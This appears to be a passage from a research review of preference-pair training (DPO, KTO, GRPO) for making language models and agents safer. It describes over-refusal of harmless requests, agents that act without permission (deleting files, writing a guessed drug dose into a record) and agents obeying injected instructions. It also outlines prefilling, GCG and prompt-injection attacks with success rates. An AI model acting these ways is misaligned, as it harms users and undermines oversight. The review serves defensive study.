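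The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. The GCG attack adds a computer-optimised string of text to the end of a request.

| Training | Prefilling, Llama | Prefilling, Gemma | GCG, Llama | GCG, Gemma | Harmless refused, Llama | Harmless refused, Gemma |
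|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7 | 34.6 | 30.7 | 19.0 | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Supervised | 7.1 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 45.6 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 44.0 | 44.0 |

DPO made both models safer, but prefilling attacks succeeded three to six times as often after DPO as after supervised training. DPO did slightly better than supervised training against GCG, although those attacks had been optimised against the original models and might have succeeded more often if adapted to the trained models. Multi-turn attacks remained effective against Llama after every kind of training. In the 94 test conversations, DOOR stopped only three more attacks than DPO.

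The DPO models also refused more harmless requests than the supervised ones, which suggests that DPO does teach refusal. It may teach the model to open with a refusal but not to return to one later. When Zhao and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals token by token, they found that DPO had mostly changed the first few tokens of a response, while supervised training with harmful openings had changed later positions more evenly. A prefilling attack skips the early tokens that DPO mostly changed. The supervised data also closely resembled the attack, since in both the response starts with a harmful answer and the model then refuses or doesn't. Adding such openings to the training data helped DPO less than it helped supervised training.

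The researchers also measured the probability of refusal tokens that follow a harmful opening. DPO lowered this probability relative to the original model, so displacement occurred even though every training pair had a clear safety difference. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, by contrast, the chosen refusals became more likely after training on human-labelled pairs. Several differences between the two measurements might explain this. The SORRY-Bench refusals began at the start of the response, where the model had trained on them, and training lasted one epoch instead of ten. Although DPO made the measured refusals after a harmful opening less likely, it still reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks.

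### Model size, data and prior behaviour

| Experiment | Parameters | Training pairs | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, all on-policy pairs | 2 and 8 billion | About 370, mostly two refusals | Refused 74–81% of harmful requests | Refused 33–55% |
| Manacá, second attempt | 1.7 billion | The model's own compliance against a refusal | Complied with harmful requests | Refused 0 of 16 |
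| Dual-objective study | 2 and 8 billion | 400, each a refusal against compliance | 35–55% of prefilling attacks succeeded | 6–21% succeeded |

Model size explains little of the difference in results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less safe in one experiment and safer in another, even though both drew some of their prompts from the same benchmark. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the larger model's refusal rate fell more than the smaller model's, but the two models came from different developers and started with different refusal rates.

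The makeup of the preference pairs more likely explains Llama's opposite results. One dataset consisted mostly of ties and the other had none, and within the SORRY-Bench experiment, replacing the ties with human-labelled contrasts prevented the drop. However, the two Llama experiments are not a controlled test, because they also differed in β, training length and whether the data included ordinary instructions.

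Manacá's on-policy pairs also contrasted a refusal with compliance, but that contrast was not enough to teach it to refuse. The chat models usually began their responses to harmful requests with a refusal, so DPO could strengthen or damage an existing behaviour. Manacá usually complied, so DPO had to replace that behaviour, and even a large relative increase in the probability of a very unlikely refusal left it unlikely. An agent that routinely deletes files without asking presents a similar problem. Supervised training got Manacá to refuse, and it might also have made refusals likely enough for preference pairs to refine them, but Menezes and colleagues did not run DPO after that stage.

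## Agent experiments that compare ways of building pairs

The refusal experiments differed in data, loss and model, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the pairs. A few agent studies come closer to a controlled comparison by keeping the model and most of the training procedure fixed while changing how the pairs are built or how a judge compares the agent's attempts.

### How SafeBranch builds a pair

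Lee and colleagues trained a simulated household robot controlled by Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that takes images and text. The tasks came from IS-Bench, a benchmark of 161 household tasks, 110 of which involve a safety risk. The method relies on a simulator that can check formal safety rules and restore any earlier state.

In one task, the robot has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel. It soaks the towel, then proposes wiping the fan while the fan is still running. A rule check catches this before the robot acts. GPT-4o, acting as critic, uses the scene and the history to write a hint to turn the fan off first. Given the hint, the robot's model proposes turning the fan off. This becomes the chosen action, and wiping the running fan becomes the rejected one.

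The robot then declares the task finished with the sink still on. A second check, which runs at the end of each task, detects the hazard. The critic chooses the step to return to, and the simulator rolls back to it. Here only the last step has to change, so in the new pair turning off the sink is the preferred action and finishing is the rejected one. If the robot had put an object in a dangerous place, the critic would send it back to the step where it did so.

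Over 608 attempts, the checks fired 853 times, 268 before an action and 585 at the end of a task. These events gave 753 pairs, or 743 after Lee and colleagues merged duplicates. A language-model judge accepted 675, keeping a pair only if the safe action made sense without the hint, could be carried out, and removed the hazard. The researchers then reviewed the pairs themselves and kept 633. Of these, 158 came from tasks reserved for evaluation, which left 475 for training.

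In 67 of the candidate pairs, the supposedly safe action exactly repeated the unsafe one. The judge removed 60 of these pairs, which made up most of its rejections, and the researchers removed the other seven. Each output also contains a sentence of reasoning, so DPO on such a pair could have trained only the wording of that sentence. Pairs of two refusals had the same defect in the SORRY-Bench experiment.

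Deleting the hint from the training prompt also made a large difference. Lee and colleagues trained a second set of models on data that kept the hints, then tested them without hints. These models completed 13.8% of tasks safely, compared with 28.1% for models trained the same way with the hints removed. In one case, a model trained with hints justified its action by citing guidance that was not in its prompt.

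### Branch pairs against whole trajectories

In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues used the same model for every method and training sets of matched size. One version of DPO paired whole safe attempts with whole unsafe ones. A stricter version used only attempts that had completed the task. Imitation training used only safe behaviour, with no rejected actions. Training on the branch pairs used the ordinary DPO loss with β = 0.1, either from the start or after a short supervised warm-up on the safe actions.

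| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Safety conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.031 (1 of 32) | 0.273 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 0.656 | 0.000 (0 of 32) | 0.256 |
| DPO on whole trajectories, both successful | 0.594 | 0.000 (0 of 32) | 0.333 |
| Imitation | 0.594 | 0.219 (7 of 32) | 0.422 |
| Branch pairs alone | 0.656 | 0.250 (8 of 32) | 0.488 |
| Warm-up, then branch pairs | 0.594 | 0.281 (9 of 32) | 0.467 |

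The difference between nine safe completions and none is unlikely to be chance. Lee and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the most safe completions for each method, so whole-trajectory DPO's score of zero means it completed no task safely at any checkpoint they considered. Requiring both attempts in a pair to succeed didn't help, so the failure doesn't come from rewarding attempts that stayed safe by doing nothing.

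The advantage over imitation is much less certain. It is only two tasks, and adding the warm-up to branch pairs improves the result by only one task. The experiment used the same 32 tasks to choose checkpoints and to report results, and it trained each method only once. Either of these could account for a difference of one or two tasks.

Two larger test sets provide a little more evidence. One adds an extra object to each scene, and the other replaces the object the robot must handle with an unfamiliar one. On the 147 tasks of the first set, training on branch pairs after a warm-up scored 0.355 for safe completion and imitation scored 0.347, a difference of about one task. On the 138 tasks of the second, the scores were 0.469 and 0.434. Branch pairs had a clearer lead in the share of safety conditions met, with 0.589 against 0.390 on the first set and 0.795 against 0.689 on the second. Every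 trained model with a nonzero score on the original 32 tasks completed a larger share of the altered tasks safely, so the altered tasks may be easier or closer to the training data.

The failure of whole-trajectory DPO also has more than one possible cause. The branch pairs took their safe actions from a critic's corrections, whereas the trajectory pairs used the robot's own safe attempts. Safe attempts were probably scarce, since the untrained model completed only one evaluation task in 32 safely. (Plaut had a wider supply for ToolEmu, with trajectories from 27 models.) Imitation used no rejected actions and still produced seven safe completions, so better examples of safe behaviour may explain much of the gap. A cleaner test would let the robot continue from each corrected action to the end of the task, then pair that whole trajectory with the original unsafe one, so that both methods learn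 from the same corrections.

The same branch pairs were also useful when Lee and colleagues trained with APO-zero, another preference loss. It reached 0.219 when training began from the original model, but only 0.125 after the warm-up.

### The decline with further training

After the warm-up, training on branch pairs produced the best result, 0.281, at step 30. The result then fell to 0.161 at step 50 and 0.034 at step 150, by which point the robot completed only 0.310 of the tasks, safely or not.

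Likelihood displacement could produce such a decline, but Lee and colleagues do not report the probability of the chosen action at any checkpoint. Performance under imitation training also fell, from 19 completed tasks at step 30 to three at step 60. Imitation training uses no rejected actions, so displacement by a rejected action can't explain that decline. Overtraining on a small dataset could instead explain both declines.

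Without the warm-up, safe completion was steadier. It peaked at 0.250 at step 90 and was still 0.188 at step 210. Ren and Sutherland found that longer fine-tuning before DPO made the later falls in probability worse. That would fit the difference seen here, but there was only one run with the warm-up and one without.

### Mistakes the agent is likely to make

Lee and colleagues took their rejected actions from mistakes the robot had made. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, deliberately sought out such mistakes, although their tasks concern competence, not safety. At each step of an expert trajectory, they sampled four next actions from the model being trained and discarded any that were unreadable or equivalent to the expert's. The most likely remaining action became the rejected one, and the expert's action was the chosen one. If no actions remained, they skipped the step. The agent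 never carried out the sampled actions, so the method needs no simulator.

The comparison included ETO, which applies DPO to whole trajectories. On τ-bench retail, where an agent handles customer requests in a simulated shop, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 41.4% of tasks with same-step pairs and 20.9% with ETO. These are averages over three seeds, and the ETO runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. The 2-billion-parameter model succeeded on 35.2% of tasks with same-step pairs and 28.5% with ETO.

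But sharing a decision point was not enough by itself. The full method adds an anchor term that keeps the model imitating the expert, and rewrites each pair in several formats so that the model does not learn to prefer one. The ablations on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, test some of these parts separately.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with several formats | 83.4% | 72.4% |
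| Full method | 90.9% | 76.5% |
| Full method without the anchor | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full method without the warm-up | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the anchor, training on same-step pairs did worse than imitation alone. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it also did worse than ETO, which scored 85.3%. Chen and Yuille added the anchor to prevent displacement of the expert's actions. Such displacement would explain these results, but accuracy scores can't confirm that it was the cause. Without the warm-up, the models' outputs were so malformed that the scoring program rejected all of them.

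The anchor dominates the training signal. Chen and Yuille set β to 0.008 and reduce it further for longer actions, so at the start of preference training the preference term raises the probability of the expert's action with a weight of at most 0.004. The anchor's weight is 0.5, at least 125 times as large. Some of the gain over imitation may therefore come from additional imitation during the preference stage.

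They also varied the number of sampled actions. Accuracy was higher with two to four samples than with one, then levelled off. Drawing more samples lets the method pick a more likely mistake, but it also raises the chance that a step yields a usable mistake at all. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Tool calls that differ in one value

In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) built pairs of nearly identical tool calls. A larger model took a correct call and introduced one error from a checklist, such as a missing parameter, an empty value or a value of the wrong type. In one example, the correct call computes the area of a polygon from its corners, and the rejected version adds an unnecessary parameter, "n": 4.

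When the researchers trained on these pairs with DPO, the log probabilities of the correct and incorrect calls both fell. This is likelihood displacement, which the theory most clearly predicts for near misses. The researchers also reported that the gradient almost vanished, and switched to a different loss.

That loss is Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO. Its name refers to the psychologists behind prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO scores each output separately as good or bad, so, as *GPO* (2025) points out, it doesn't need pairs. Let r be the log of an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Then

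loss for a good output = λ₊ [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

loss for a bad output = λ₋ [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The reference point z₀ measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model, and training treats it as a constant. The coefficients λ₊ and λ₋ weight the good and bad outputs.

Cui and colleagues say the DPO gradient vanishes because the two calls have nearly equal log probabilities and the implicit reward margin is close to zero. Neither reason is sufficient to make the gradient vanish. A pair with zero margin still has DPO's usual starting weight of β/2. Equal log probabilities don't imply equal gradients either. If two values each have a probability of 0.5, their log probabilities are equal, but raising one lowers the other.

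Any cancellation must come from the gradients of the two responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same factor as Yuan and colleagues for the change in the chosen response's probability, ‖g+‖² − g+·g−, which goes to zero as the two gradients become equal. The two responses' contributions to the update cancel before the token where the calls first differ and may nearly cancel after it, but they reinforce each other at that token. The combined gradient can be small compared with that of two unrelated calls, particularly if the model represents the two differing tokens similarly, but it doesn't disappear.

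The training curves support the same conclusion. Both log probabilities fell, which could not have happened if the updates had vanished. A small gradient during training may also mean that the model has already separated the two responses in each pair.

At the first step, KTO has the same cancellation as DPO. Both r and z₀ are zero, so the weight on each output is β/4 if λ₊ and λ₋ are 1, and the update for a pair trained together is the DPO update at half the size. The two losses differ later. For example, if the log probability of the correct call has fallen by 5 and that of the incorrect call by 15, with β = 0.1 and z₀ still near zero, KTO pushes the correct call up about 1.6 times as strongly as it pushes the incorrect one down, while DPO still weights them equally. The proof that KTO favours the correct token assumes an imbalance of this kind.

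This protection is limited because KTO's weight shrinks when an output moves far from the reference point in either direction. If the correct call's log probability falls by 50, its weight is less than 3% of the starting value, so KTO does little to raise the probability again. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) suggests that this saturation explains KTO's weak performance in that paper's experiments.

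In the study by Cui and colleagues, KTO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for correct tool names and parameters from 64.7 to 73.4 across five test sets. They report only training curves for DPO, not this score, so the experiment doesn't establish that KTO works better than DPO on these pairs.

To compare ways of choosing negatives, they also trained four Qwen2.5 models with KTO on errors from a general checklist, then on errors from a checklist that also described the mistakes specific to each tool. On the Seal-Tools test set, the average score was 50.5 without training, 79.0 with general errors and 89.2 with tool-specific ones. So carefully made near misses can be valuable training data, at least under KTO.

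### Pairwise and yes-or-no rewards

A comparison of two attempts can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, without a fixed dataset of pairs. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tested this in MOSAIC, which trains agents to run a safety check before acting and to refuse when necessary. They used GRPO with four attempts at each task. GPT-4o compared every attempt with each of the other three, and an attempt earned 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

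For the alternative, GPT-4o judged each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate. Agarwal and colleagues ran this comparison only on Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, "prompt injection" means an attack that plants instructions in the text an agent reads.

| Measure | Before training | Yes-or-no reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
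| Score on harmless tasks not refused | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Injections obeyed, in the user's prompt | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Injections obeyed, in a tool's output | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The pairwise reward made the agent refuse more often, including on harmless tasks, but the agent also did better on the harmless tasks it attempted. If a refused harmless task counts as zero, the overall score is 0.52 with pairwise rewards and 0.49 with yes-or-no rewards.

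Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to timing. One agent may refuse a harmful request at once, while another follows an injected instruction for several steps and then stops. Neither completes the harmful task, so a single score may treat them alike, but a direct comparison favours the early refusal. This explanation is plausible, but their tables only count refusals and don't show when they happened.

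The yes-or-no judge also had instructions that an agent should refuse harmful tasks straight away, so it could already have marked a late stop as inappropriate. But it could not rank two inappropriate attempts. When all four attempts get the same verdict, GRPO learns nothing from that part of the reward. A score from 0 to 10 might have removed much of the difference, but the experiment did not include one.

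An example from the paper suggests why harmless refusals rose. A user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge gave first place to an attempt that found and read a relevant file. It ranked a refusal second, above two attempts that gave general answers, even though its instructions said that agents should not refuse harmless tasks.

Comparing whole trajectories evidently helped in MOSAIC, although whole-trajectory DPO failed in the SafeBranch experiment. MOSAIC kept sampling new attempts from the policy as it changed, whereas DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs. MOSAIC's results therefore concern the form of the reward and don't establish which pairs suit DPO.

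### Shared context and similar actions

The pairs that worked best for SafeBranch came from the same moment in the same attempt. This result conflicts less than it seems to with the theoretical case against training on similar responses, because a pair can share the context before a decision even when the two decisions have little in common.

In a branch pair, the context is part of the prompt, so no term in the loss raises or lowers the probability of its tokens. If two whole trajectories begin with identical steps, the upward and downward effects on the probability of those steps cancel. This holds for a shared context of any length.

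Similarity between actions matters because their tokens are part of the responses. When two responses share words after the point where they first differ, lowering the probability of those words in the rejected response can also lower it in the preferred one. The fan example has little of this overlap. The safe output begins with "Turning off the electric fan" and the unsafe one with "The paper towel has been soaked", and they end in different commands. The polygon calls are nearly identical, and the correct call did become less likely.

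A long shared context could still affect the risk indirectly, by making the model represent the two responses more similarly even when their words differ. According to the embedding theory, the risk depends on that similarity. Lee and colleagues did not measure it for their pairs.

Some pairs share both the context and most of the action. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training web agents, recommends pairing a correct and an incorrect action from different attempts that reached the same page. One of its examples of an incorrect action sets a priority field to "Low" when the user asked for "High". Pairing it with the correct action would give a branch pair that is also a near miss.

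The same choice arises in the disk task. Once the agent has listed the files, a developer can pair asking the user, as the preferred action, with one of two rejected actions: deleting at once, or warning and then deleting. Both are branch pairs, so the SafeBranch result doesn't favour either. An experiment comparing them would have to vary only the rejected action at a fixed decision point and record the probability of asking throughout training.

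## Agent training runs that use a single kind of pair

Three more projects used preference pairs to make models safer when they handle tools, untrusted text or harmful images. All three improved the safety scores they measured, but each built its rejected examples in only one way. The results therefore show that a training method can work as a whole, but not how much the choice of rejected examples contributed.

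### Pairs with a wide gap in judged safety

Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the ToolEmu pairs: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of the drug Metformin for a patient but doesn't give the amount. Before training, Qwen 2.5 guessed a dose and wrote it into the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

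Each run used pairs from 72 tasks for training and kept the other 72 for testing. Two judge models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored the data separately. Plaut tested every trained model with the judge that had not labelled its training data, so a model could not score well just by learning one judge's scoring patterns. The table averages the scores over the four models and both judges.

| Training | Safety, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
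|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Safety | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.48 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 2.05 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 1.46 | 2.21 | 2.21 |

Safety training raised the average safety score by about 1.0 point at β = 0.05 and 0.8 at β = 0.1. It also lowered helpfulness by 0.7 and 0.5 points, respectively.

After the later helpfulness training, the model kept an average of 84% of its safety advantage over a model trained only for helpfulness, at both values of β. Plaut had expected it to lose most of that advantage. The figure depends on the judge. The same calculation on each judge's average scores gives about 100% with Qwen and about 70% with GPT-5 mini.

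A bigger problem with the 84% is that helpfulness training did not make the original models more helpful on average. They scored 2.22 before it and 2.21 after. Safety may have survived largely because the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but has not ruled it out. The training did raise the helpfulness of the safety-trained models by 0.14.

Across all training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). The tasks do not seem to require this trade-off, since safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated across the trajectories in the training data, and GPT-5.1 scored well on both. Plaut also trained models on pairs chosen by the average of the two scores, but they fell on the same line. That dataset was much smaller, with 2,093 pairs under one judge and 3,580 under the other, compared with 11,073 and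 13,380 for pairs chosen by safety alone.

Plaut's choice of safety pairs may explain part of the trade-off. An agent that refuses the whole task typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while one that gathers information and then completes the task safely scores 3 for both. The rule for safety pairs ignores helpfulness, so either can be the chosen trajectory. SafeBranch avoided this by requiring both actions in a pair to keep the task on track.

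### What a two-point gap admits and excludes

Safety scores on ToolEmu are whole numbers from 0 to 3, so requiring a gap of at least 2 allows only three combinations: 3 against 1, 3 against 0, and 2 against 0. With 27 trajectories for each of 144 tasks, there were 50,544 possible pairs. This rule kept 22% of them under Qwen's scores and 26% under GPT-5 mini's. Plaut adopted it to make the preference clearer, which is sensible because a one-point difference could easily be a judging error.

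Under this rule, a trajectory that scores 2 can only be the chosen member of a pair, because nothing scores 4. Yet a score of 2 means that the agent took a risky action without permission and might have caused mild harm, for example by deleting a file that the user could probably recover. Training never directly penalizes such a trajectory, and rewards it whenever the alternative was a likely disaster. Many near misses probably score 2.

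Requiring a wide score gap excludes pairs with similar risks, but it can still admit other near misses with similar wording, because the judges score likely consequences and not resemblance. An agent that warns the user and then deletes important files without waiting can score as badly as one that deletes them without a warning. Two trajectories that differ only in a file path could be two or three points apart if one clears a temporary folder and the other wipes the home directory.

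The gap also doesn't measure how likely the policy is to produce either trajectory. The four models tended to act too soon themselves, so their behaviour often resembled the rejected behaviour. But the exact rejected text usually came from another model, and the chosen text may have been even less like what the four models would produce. Plaut added OpenAI models to the data collection because no open-weight model behaved safely enough. GPT-5 mini gave GPT-5 an average safety score of 2.28 and the open-weight models averages between 0.90 and 1.42. So in many pairs, a more capable OpenAI model probably wrote the safe trajectory and an open-weight model the unsafe one. DPO could therefore have trained the four models to favour the OpenAI models' style along with their caution.

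NeMo provides a partial check, since Plaut excluded it from the data collection and it responded to training much as the others did. But Plaut did not try other gap sizes, record log probabilities or train on the safe trajectories alone.

### Rejected answers that obey an injected instruction

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, used DPO to train models to ignore prompt injections in documents, web pages and other outside data. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who measured ranking accuracy.)

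They started with an ordinary dataset of instructions, accompanying data and good answers. They took each example that had data and added an instruction from another, randomly selected example. The chosen response answers the original instruction, and the rejected response answers the added one. In their illustration, the user wants a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the data ends with a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The chosen response is the code, and the rejected one is a sentence about dinosaurs being extinct.

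Both answers were already in the dataset, so nobody had to write or judge them. The rejected behaviour was also a realistic mistake, since the most successful hand-written attack on each of the five models worked between 51% and 90% of the time without a defence. However, the two responses in each pair have almost nothing in common.

Chen and colleagues compared their method, SecAlign, with StruQ, an earlier defence that trains on injected inputs but uses only the good answers. They argue that a language model has so many possible outputs that making one answer more likely does little to suppress a particular bad one. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected answers was about −140 after StruQ and about −300 after SecAlign. For a 100-token answer, these would correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05. They report that the extra suppression did not affect the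 chosen answers. This is expected under the theory of displacement when responses are so dissimilar, but they did not run the same test with similar ones.

The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack on each model, as measured at the time.

| Model | No defence | StruQ (good answers only) | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |
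| Llama-7B | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 43% | 9% |

StruQ already held the success rate of hand-written attacks to 4% or less, and SecAlign reduced it to zero. Rejected answers therefore seem to have helped most against attacks that were very different from the training examples.

Of the three projects, this one comes closest to isolating the value of having rejected examples, but the loss also changed, and the last three models in the table had a separate round of ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. The project does not show which rejected examples work best. Its main tests were also easy in one respect, because the injected instruction was always to print the word "Hacked", which looks nothing like a normal answer.

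### An unintended lesson from the pairs

A year later, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original recipe could make an agent much worse at completing tasks. Applying it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct cut the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 59.8% to 6.2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks.

They traced much of the damage to where the injections appeared. In the original data, every injected instruction came at the end of the input, so a model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many agent tasks, the developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request comes last. In one AgentDojo example, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the trained model returned an empty response. Every pair was labeled correctly, but ignoring the last instruction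 also separated the good answers from the bad ones, so DPO rewarded that shortcut.

The new recipe places about half of the injections at the start of the data and has the model write both responses before training begins. The chosen response is the model's answer to the original task without the injection, and the rejected response is its answer to the injected instruction alone. The table compares versions of this recipe. SEP is a separate benchmark of injected instructions in ordinary text tasks.

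| Author of both responses | Position of injections | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | SEP attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| The model itself | End | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| The model itself | Start or end | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | Start or end | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | Start or end | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |

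The zeros for AgentDojo attacks are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because an agent that completes few tasks has few chances to carry out an attacker's instructions. The improvement over the untrained model, from 59.8% to 84.5%, was specific to this Llama model. Three other models completed 1 to 2 percentage points fewer tasks after the same training.

Training on responses from GPT-5 left the model much more vulnerable than training on its own responses did. One possible reason is that GPT-5's wording was unlikely under the policy, so training against it did little to suppress the answers that the model would have given. Low likelihood alone doesn't explain the difference, however, because text-davinci-003 also wrote its responses independently of the policy, and training on them gave an SEP attack rate as low as training on the model's own. The researchers also changed the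 source of the chosen and rejected responses at the same time, so either or both could be the cause.

Even when the model wrote the rejected responses itself, it saw only the injected instruction, so those responses are not samples of the mistake in context. Given the whole input, it might have answered the instruction differently or not at all.

Later evaluations, including those by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found that strong attacks adapted to the defended models still usually succeeded.

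They attribute part of this weakness to the DPO reference model, which is the undefended model reading the injected text. They instead compute the reference probabilities with the injection removed. At the first step, this changes the weight on a pair from β/2 to βσ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far the injection shifts the undefended model's log odds towards the rejected response. With β = 0.1, a pair with no shift keeps the usual weight of 0.05, while a shift of 30 raises it to 0.095. Unlike DPO's starting weight or a judged safety gap, this weight reflects how susceptible the model is to each injection.

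With the same training pairs in the same order, this loss lowered the log probability of the rejected responses to about −700, compared with about −400 for DPO. In separate runs that trained on stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2.4 to 4.6 times less often with the new loss than with DPO. Some of this benefit may come simply from larger weights. A model asked for a Python function is unlikely to discuss dinosaurs, so adding the dinosaur question probably causes a large shift in almost every pair of this kind.

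### Wrong answers closer to the right one

*LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the near misses that SecAlign left out. In one example, the user asks whether a forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day, and the correct output is "True". In a Meta-SecAlign pair, the injected instruction might ask for a multiplication, which makes the rejected response "98". *LocalAlign* instead has a language model write an injected instruction whose answer is wrong but plausible in context. In this example, the instruction asks whether the forecast suggests rain, and the rejected response is "False".

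LocalAlign begins with ordinary Meta-SecAlign training, so that the correct response is already fairly likely, and then gives more weight to pairs with closer responses. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, simple attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time after Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% after LocalAlign. In ablations, the initial training, the closer responses and the weighting each appeared to help.

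This is good evidence that near misses can improve a defence. It does not show whether their similarity or their likelihood is responsible, since Gong and colleagues chose close responses partly because they expected a model to produce them more easily. For example, "False" is more similar to "True" than "98" is, and it is also a more likely mistake on a true-or-false question.

### Rejected traces made by perturbation

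Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, trained vision-language models to reason through a safety decision in named steps, which they call virtual tools. The model might read the text in an image in one step, assess the user's intent in another, and decide whether to refuse in a third. It writes out every step itself and runs no external software, so the study concerns structured reasoning, not an agent's real actions.

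The DPO stage used 18,654 pairs. For the chosen responses, Gemini 3.0 Pro produced a trace of suitable steps followed by an answer. For the rejected ones, Xu and colleagues defined five types of error:

- leaving out an essential step
- using a step that does not suit the task
- writing content that does not match the step's name
- inventing facts or getting them wrong
- breaking the logic between one step and the next

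Gemini first introduced these errors into 3,000 good traces, with one type drawn at random for each. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the edited traces. This perturbation model generated a flawed trace for every input in the DPO dataset, and these traces, rather than Gemini's edited ones, served as the rejected responses.

An edited trace can be nearly identical to the original and still be very unlikely under the policy. Suppose an edit changes 20 tokens of a 300-token trace, leaving 93% of the text the same. If the policy gave each original token a probability of 0.9 and gives each replacement 0.05, the edit lowers the log probability by about 58, even if the probabilities of the other tokens don't change. A policy that has learned to check for harm might skip the check quite often, but almost never write a harm-checking step that describes the colours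 in the picture.

Generating the traces probably makes them smoother than editing them directly would, and less similar to the chosen traces. Xu and colleagues describe the generated traces as on-distribution and challenging for the target model. But they come from the distribution of the perturbation model, which was trained on flawed traces, while the policy had just been trained on 6,000 good ones. One of the two policies, with 7 billion parameters, was also larger than the perturbation model. Without log probabilities, it is unclear whether the rejected traces resemble the policy's own mistakes.

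The table shows the percentage of responses that received the highest possible score from GPT-5-mini, averaged over five safety benchmarks.

| Training | Safety, 3B | Safety, 7B | Helpfulness, 3B | Helpfulness, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| Supervised | 65.9 | 73.2 | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 70.8 | 77.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 81.7 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 76.1 |
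| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 84.4 | 86.3 | 71.1 | 80.8 |

DPO raised helpfulness more than safety in both models. This fits the choice of errors, most of which concern general reasoning quality. Adding DPO before GRPO still improved safety, but only by 2.7 points in the smaller model and 1.9 in the larger.

Some of the DPO gain may not depend on the rejected traces. The DPO stage used three times as many good traces as the supervised stage. Supervised training on the additional good traces would show how much the rejected ones contributed.

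### Likelihood, similarity and the missing controls

The table below places the three sources of rejected examples by how likely the examples were before training and how similarly the policy represented the two members of a pair. The placements are inferences from how the researchers built the data, because none of them measured either property.

| Source of rejected examples | Likelihood under the policy | Similarity to the chosen response | Missing comparison |
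|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu trajectories at least 2 points less safe | Behaviour often likely, exact text mostly from other models | Varies, since only the task has to match | Narrower gaps; training on safe trajectories alone |
| SecAlign answers to injected instructions | Behaviour likely before training; exact text from a dataset, or from the model itself in the later version | Low | A different author for the rejected response only |
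| SaFeR-ToolKit flawed traces | Uncertain, since a separate model wrote them | Same format, often similar steps | Each type of error separately; training on good traces alone |

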